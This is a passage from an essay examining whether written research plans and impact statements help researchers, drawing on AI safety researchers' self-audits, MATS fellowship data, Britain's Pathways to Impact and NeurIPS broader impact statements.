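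Finally, people trust impact they can count. Rowe has given about $52,000 to charities he considers highly effective, and puts $30,000 of "counterfactually good donations" at the top of his list of achievements. He feels the impact of his donations much more tangibly than the impact of his work. His confidence that most people interested in effective altruism should earn money to give away rose from 60% in 2014 to 85% in 2024. But much of his work has not yet had a chance to show results, so the lack of results doesn't mean it failed.

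The $30,000 figure is also less reliable than it looks. Rowe derives it from salaries he might have earned outside the movement, and it seems to be the extra amount he would have donated effectively in such a job. If so, it is a cost of the career he chose, not a benefit. He leaves out most of what he would have given after 2019 because it would have gone to farmed animal charities, which he has largely stopped believing in. His confidence that the best animal welfare projects target farmed vertebrates fell from 95% to 10% over the decade, so he would have reached a different total if he had calculated it a few years earlier. He acknowledges that the post is not rigorous.

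### How often to doubt the plan

The writers suggest different remedies. The Paris speaker wants more people to schedule regular sessions where they seriously try to refute their own thesis, and to act with conviction between sessions. Another AI safety researcher, after noticing that they tended to spend too long on details, now sets aside one day a week, usually Friday, to step back and question the assumptions behind their work.

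A weekly session of this kind would probably make Cotra's cycle worse. It helped her more to write with someone else. At METR she wrote a report with a co-author who was always available, and doubts that had once lasted for weeks tended to go away when they talked. The writing became much easier, but she was back in the doubting phase once the report was done.

Researchers can tell which advice applies to them by counting the plans they started and the projects they finished in the past two years. Someone with one plan and no recent doubts about it should schedule a session to review it. Someone with six plans and one finished project should agree with a colleague not to reopen the current plan before its review date.

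A researcher who had published a long critique of interpretability later reviewed it section by section and rated how likely each claim was to be right, on a five-step scale from above 90% to below 10%. Rating claims separately lets a researcher reject one step in the argument for a project without rejecting the whole project.

Bailey planned "loosely" to leave the field if he couldn't get a job in it and failed twice to get funding. None of the five published statements had as clear a stopping condition. He also separates his "job", which is what the task force hired him to do, from his "mission", which is to reduce existential risk. He thinks the biggest threat to the mission is that policymakers will ignore what the task force tells them. He plans to watch for this, because he could do the job well and still fail at the mission.

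Turner's remedy is to say the painful thing aloud. In January 2023 he began working on steering vectors, which change a model's behaviour when added to its internal activity. He wrote down a 60% chance that they would be a big deal for language models, and dozens of papers followed. Later, at Google DeepMind, he and a colleague tried to use them to raise the benchmark scores of Google's Gemini models, and failed. Turner noticed that he was looking for excuses, asked himself what hurt most, and realised it was losing a bet. He then made himself say that he had been wrong to be excited about this direction and that Ryan Greenblatt, another researcher, had been more right. He writes that it was easier after that.

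His career also comes closest to showing whether an audit improves later work. He published his list of mistakes in 2022 and moved from theory to experiments at the end of that year, and other researchers soon built on the results. But he gives other reasons for the move: AI was advancing quickly and he wanted a concrete impact, he was tired of arguing on LessWrong, and a colleague had persuaded him that people adopt a theory when they see it do something they can't do themselves. He might have made the move without writing the list.

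## What records of required and graded statements show

One person's account, such as Turner's, can't settle whether an audit improves later work. Programmes that require a statement from everyone also have records of people with nothing dramatic to report. MATS has graded its fellows' research plans for years. Britain's research councils required impact plans from grant applicants for about a decade, and a large machine learning conference required impact statements from its authors in 2020, though none of the three was designed as an experiment.

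### What MATS fellows reported

In winter 2023–24, MATS asked its 63 fellows to rate four of their own abilities out of 10 at the start and end of the programme. One was constructing theories of change. A 10 meant that a well-developed theory informed the fellow's current research, and a 5 meant a rough idea of the risks from AI but a weak grasp of which research agendas mattered most.

Fellows' self-ratings of this ability rose by 1.25 points on average, the smallest of the four gains. Their ratings rose by 1.93 points for knowledge of the field, 1.53 for technical skill and 1.35 for research taste. The differences are small, but MATS had given theories of change a lot of attention. Every fellow had to write a plan containing one, and Aird ran a workshop on the subject.

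Without a control group, we can't tell how much of the 1.25-point gain came from MATS, let alone from the plan. In a survey at the start, 24% of fellows expected that without MATS they would have spent the winter on alignment research with no mentor, and another 13% with one. These fellows would probably have become better at planning anyway. If they would have gained 0.8 points without MATS, for example, the programme added less than half a point.

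People's standards also change as they learn. Some fellows rated themselves lower at the end than at the start, and MATS suggests that they may have realised how little they had understood. So a fellow who gives herself a 6 both times may have improved a great deal. But people who have just given ten weeks to a programme also have a reason to believe it helped them.

The grades on the plans don't rely on self-report. Ten former fellows marked the plans, and the median score was 76 out of 100. The medians for the three parts were 15 out of 20 for the threat model, 32 out of 40 for the theory of change, and 32 out of 40 for the planned activities. MATS concluded that most fellows could produce and present a research plan effectively. But nobody marked a plan from the first day of the programme, so the fellows might have scored just as well on arrival.

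The one outside test of the plans came when many fellows reused parts of them in applications to the Long-Term Future Fund, which supported 30 of the 42 fellows who applied. The fund found most of the applications convincing, which is what MATS had designed the plan to achieve. This is weaker evidence about the plans themselves, because the fund may already have thought well of people MATS had selected, and there is no success rate for similar applicants who had not written a plan.

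MATS could learn more by asking a random half of its fellows to write the plan in week two and the other half in week eight. In week five, outsiders who didn't know each fellow's group could judge everyone's choice of project.

### An unsigned analysis of the grades

More figures come from *MATS fellow selection* (2026), a collection of 31 analyses generated on 10 May 2026. It names no author and is hosted outside MATS's web domain. No confirmation from MATS has turned up, although its site may have one. The collection describes a fault in an application form and lists mentors who dropped out, which suggests that the writer had access to internal records. It also contains the phrase "Saved to project memory", which suggests that an AI assistant did part of the work.

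The summary reports that application data can explain no more than about 25% of mentors' evaluations, but then lists 34% for one cohort. It also reports that mentors' average ratings stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10 over four cohorts. But in *the bar at MATS has raised every program for 4 years now*, a commenter who speaks for MATS includes mentor ratings among the measures that have consistently risen, without showing the data. At least one of these accounts must be wrong or incomplete, so the figures below can't support a conclusion on their own.

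One of the 31 analyses, *Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?*, compares the scores of fellows' research plans with their mentors' evaluations. It uses rank correlations, which are 1 if both measures put the fellows in the same order and 0 if the two orders are unrelated.

| Cohort | Fellows | Correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.0 | 72 | 0.23 | −0.01 to 0.44 |
| 8.0 | 98 | 0.11 | −0.10 to 0.31 |
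| 9.0 | 86 | 0.06 | −0.16 to 0.27 |

The analysis gives no intervals. Those in the table come from a standard approximation, which first converts each correlation *ρ* to a scale on which its error is roughly normal:

> *z* = ½ ln((1 + *ρ*) / (1 − *ρ*)), with standard error √(1.06 / (*n* − 3))

For the first cohort, *z* is 0.234 and the standard error is √(1.06 / 69) = 0.124. Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors gives −0.009 to 0.477, which converts back to a correlation between −0.01 and 0.44.

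All three intervals include zero, the first only just. The data don't establish the decrease in correlations that the analysis describes. The correlations for the first and last cohorts differ by 0.174 on the *z* scale, with a standard error of 0.168. If the true correlation were the same in both, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 30% of the time. Pooling the cohorts gives a correlation of about 0.13, with an interval from roughly zero to 0.25, so a small, constant positive correlation would fit the figures well. The rubric also changed between cohorts, which makes any trend harder to interpret.

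The plan scores had almost no correlation with whether fellows later published or how many papers they published. The analysis reports six correlations, ranging from −0.04 to 0.08, and calls them "generally positive", though two are negative. Fellows in the last cohort had only a few months to publish.

### Why a weak correlation does not make plans useless

Plan graders and mentors may be judging different things. A grader reads a document and asks whether the research could reduce a risk. A mentor watches someone work for weeks and scores their skill in the subject, research execution, knowledge of AI safety and commitment to the mission. *Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?*, from the same collection, reports that a single factor accounts for 60% to 69% of the variation in these four scores. It attributes this to a halo effect, where a mentor impressed by a fellow's experiments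 also gives higher marks for everything else. If so, mentors' scores would reveal little about planning in particular.

Noisy measures also weaken correlations. Suppose the true correlation between good planning and good research is 0.4, but two graders' marks for the same plans have a correlation of only 0.5, as do two mentors' ratings of the same fellows. The observed correlation would then be about 0.4 × √(0.5 × 0.5) = 0.2, close to the figure for the first cohort. Selection weakens it further, because everyone in the sample had already passed a competitive application. The collection reports that a standard coding test also failed to predict mentors' opinions. Its scores helped predict who got into MATS, but had a correlation of about zero with mentors' later ratings.

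More importantly, the correlation only compares people who wrote a plan. If writing one led every fellow to drop their worst idea, everyone would benefit equally, and the correlation between scores and later performance could still be zero. Able people may also write good plans and do good research, which would produce a high correlation even if writing the plan had no effect on anyone. The analysis recommends keeping the plan as an exercise that forces fellows to think, but not substituting its score for the mentor's judgement.

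Neither outcome measures impact. *Do application features predict post-program publications?* acknowledges that publication is a narrow outcome and depends on the project, the mentor and later opportunities. For example, a fellow who spends three months persuading a company to fix a dangerous flaw may publish nothing.

### Agreement about risks

The collection also covers a "theory of change" score from the summer 2026 applications. Applicants ranked a set of AI risks and received up to 100 points for matching a reference ordering. Mentors later ranked the applicants they wanted to work with. *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* reports that mentors ranked 15.1% of the applicants with scores in the top fifth (about 64 of 423) and 3.8% of those with scores in the bottom fifth (about 17 of 449).

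This difference is substantial, but it measures agreement with the reference ordering and selection. An applicant can put risks in the expected order without being able to explain how any research would reduce them, and MATS's mentors may simply prefer people who share their view of the field. If the early screening also used the score, that would account for part of the difference. An applicant could also score low either because they are wrong about a risk or because they have noticed something the reference ordering misses, and the score doesn't show which.

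According to the analysis, the score matters less once weaker applicants are gone. In the full pool of about 2,200, a randomly chosen applicant whom mentors ranked would have a higher score than a randomly chosen one they didn't rank about 65% of the time (95% interval 61% to 69%). Among 791 applicants for empirical research in the final stage, this fell to 61% (56% to 66%). The intervals overlap considerably, so the fall may be chance.

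### Britain's Pathways to Impact

Britain's research councils introduced Pathways to Impact in 2009. The University of Manchester's *Changes to UKRI Pathways to Impact* explains that each applicant wrote two pages on how they would engage with potential users of the research outside universities and what change they hoped to bring about. A separate summary of up to 4,000 characters described who would benefit and how. Applicants therefore had to think about outcomes, the part researchers tend to find hardest.

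UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the body that oversees the councils, removed both documents from 1 March 2020. *Pathways to Impact* (2020), its guidance for applicants in engineering and physical sciences, gives the official reasons. UKRI wanted to reduce bureaucracy and considered the format too uniform for different kinds of research. It also said that the requirement had helped to change research culture, and that a separate section was no longer needed because impact was now a core consideration throughout an application.

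An internal memo contained a blunter assessment: the information in the statements "does not, in the majority of cases, enable us to make better funding decisions". Research Professional News first reported the memo in *Memo reveals plans to scrap Pathways to Impact and Summary Impact statement*, and the introduction to an article by Benneworth and Olmos Peñuela (2020), *Coherence Front to Back Key to Usable Impact Statements*, quotes this passage.

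The way applicants wrote the statements may explain this. The University of Oxford's *What do the recent changes to Pathways to Impact mean* reports that people often left them until the end, found them hard to get right, and believed they made no real difference to funding. If applicants think a section doesn't count, they will put little work into it, and reviewers will have little reason to give it weight. This is only an impression, however, and none of these accounts reports how often a statement changed a decision.

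The government also argued that the statements made applicants forecast precisely the long-term benefits of research with unpredictable results. In *The Government wants to make applications easier*, a Research Professional News columnist did not recognise this description. UKRI's own guidance supports the columnist, because it describes a section about the *actions* researchers would take to help their findings reach the people who could use them. A researcher can plan such actions, such as meeting three officials, without predicting what the officials will decide.

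UKRI still asked about impact under the new rules. Reviewers in engineering and physical sciences judged the approach to achieving impact as part of a proposal's quality. Applicants described their impact plans in the main case for the research, where they could also name partners, and requested money to carry out those plans. In January 2022, UKRI began a consultation on the role of impact in proposals, as Research Professional News reported in *Consultation follows controversial move to scrap Pathways to Impact requirement* (2022).

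One content analysis did connect the plans with later results. For *10 lessons from grant proposals* (2016), the training company Fast Track Impact identified impact case studies that had received the top grade in Britain's 2014 assessment of university research, contacted the people responsible for most of them, and asked to share their plans. Like 3ie's collection of success stories, this sample leaves out unsuccessful plans, so it can't show whether anything in the successful ones helped.

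### NeurIPS's broader impact statements

In 2020 NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference that receives thousands of papers a year, required every author to include a statement on the possible consequences of their work for society, both good and bad. It gave little guidance, and let authors declare the statement not applicable if their paper was very theoretical.

For *AI Ethics Statements*, Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2021) collected the statements from all 1,898 accepted papers. The statements averaged 169 words, with a median of 138. The shortest was "Not applicable". The longest, in OpenAI's paper on its language model GPT-3, had 4,337 words. Some of that paper's authors had worked mainly on the questions these statements address.

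About 10% of papers (185) effectively opted out. The rate was 25% in theory and 24% in optimisation, but only 2% in applications and 1% in the social aspects of machine learning. The total depends on judgement, because 74 short statements were ambiguous and the researchers counted 45 of them as opting out. Three-quarters of theory papers did not opt out, even though their authors had been offered an easy excuse. Macrostrategy researchers, whose work is also far from application, could at least attempt a statement too.

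Authors tended to write more about benefits. Statements averaged 4.6 synonyms for "positive" and 3.6 for "negative", and words for strengths were about twice as common as words for limitations. Ashurst and colleagues call this a crude measure, because an author can imply a benefit, such as a use in healthcare, without using any of the counted words.

In *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (2021), Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos coded a random sample of 300 statements by theme. Some researchers left out negative consequences or said there were none. Others described the benefits at length and added a brief warning near the end.

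The most common impact in that sample was efficiency, in 90 statements (30%), followed by bias in 72 (24%) and robustness or reliability in 64 (21%). Authors often treated efficiency as good in itself, without saying who would do anything differently because a method ran faster. A more useful statement would include the outcome as well as the output, for example that a hospital could run the method on its own computers and stop sending patients' data elsewhere.

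In 27 statements, researchers argued that their work had no foreseeable, negative or ethical consequences because it was theoretical. In another 30, researchers also called their work theoretical but described indirect or potential consequences, such as better security tools. The difference may come from the research itself, but it may also come from how hard the researchers looked for consequences.

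Most researchers probably spent little time on the required statement. Grace Abuhamad and Claudel Rheault surveyed 50 researchers, most of whom had submitted papers that year. The majority spent less than two hours on the statement, and just under half spent less than one. Many saw it as a burden. But 16% sought outside help, and some supporters of the statement thought the thinking it involved was the most valuable part. The survey is small and can't show whether that thinking changed anyone's research.

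For 2021, NeurIPS replaced the compulsory section with a checklist that asked whether authors had discussed their work's limitations and possible negative effects on society. The programme chairs, Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, explain in *Introducing the NeurIPS 2021 Paper Checklist* (2021) that authors had wanted more guidance and more freedom over where to discuss these issues. The checklist appeared in the paper template so that authors would see it while writing. The chairs told reviewers to reward authors for being open about problems, and accepted that "no" could be a reasonable answer.

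Liu, Nanayakkara and colleagues (2022), in *Examining Responsibility and Deliberation in AI Impact Statements and Ethics Reviews*, studied papers from 2021, when the statement had become voluntary, and found discussions of social impact in 768 of them, or 32.9%. They searched for phrases such as "societal impact" and checked only 12 of the 1,566 papers in which the search found nothing. None of the 12 discussed social impact, but with so small a sample, the search could still have missed a discussion in up to about a fifth of the 1,566 papers.

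Authors who still wrote statements were not noticeably more thorough. The median statement in the main text had 113 words, fewer than the year before, though these words now counted towards the page limit. Liu and colleagues coded 231 statements in detail. Although NeurIPS had asked about negative impacts, 84 statements (36%) discussed positive ones. In 33 (14%), authors mentioned malicious users, often as if nothing could be done about them. Authors proposed a way to reduce a harm in only 26 statements (11%), and had put one into practice in five (2%).

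### Lessons for a private statement

Ruth's statement differs from all three requirements in when she writes it and what she will use it for.

| | MATS research plan | Pathways to Impact | NeurIPS, 2020 | Ruth's statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Partway through the fellowship | With the grant application | With the finished paper | Before the project |
| Main reader | Graders | Grant reviewers | Reviewers and other researchers | Ruth |
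| Decision it could change | Whether the fellow can stay longer | Whether to fund the research | Mainly how to present the paper | Which project to do |

UKRI's verdict concerned funding decisions, so it doesn't apply directly to Ruth. A document that is useless for comparing strangers' proposals can still help one researcher notice a missing auditor. But the likely reason for the failure does apply to her. Applicants thought that nothing depended on what they wrote, and even less depends on a private document that nobody else will see. Ruth's document does have a consequence, because it includes a stopping condition.

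Timing matters for the same reason. By the time NeurIPS authors wrote about a harm, they had finished the research, and the easiest responses left were to add a caveat or say nothing. If Ruth writes her statement before choosing a project, it can still change which one she chooses, but if she writes it afterwards, it will probably resemble the NeurIPS statements.

There should be less pressure to sound positive when there is no reviewer to impress. Ashurst and colleagues suggest that authors may focus on minor risks, or on those that don't threaten their own interests or their employer's. Ruth has no employer reading her statement, but she has a project she wants to do. She could ask someone who would rather she did something else to read the part about how the project might fail.

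The wording of a template also matters more than its designers may expect. Some NeurIPS authors answered the four suggested points one by one, and others copied the sentence the conference offered for work with no foreseeable consequences. Researchers will probably follow the wording of a theory of impact template as closely, so it should include a line asking what result would change their mind. It should not offer a ready-made way to skip a question. An answer of "not applicable" could require a sentence explaining why.

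Both UKRI and NeurIPS eventually moved impact out of its own section and into the main document. Ruth can do the same by putting the auditor interviews into her work plan, with dates and hours, instead of leaving them in a statement she opens twice a year. But this makes impact easier to overlook, as UKRI's later consultation and the missing discussions at NeurIPS suggest. She can reduce that risk by also keeping the one-page statement and giving a colleague the date of her April review.
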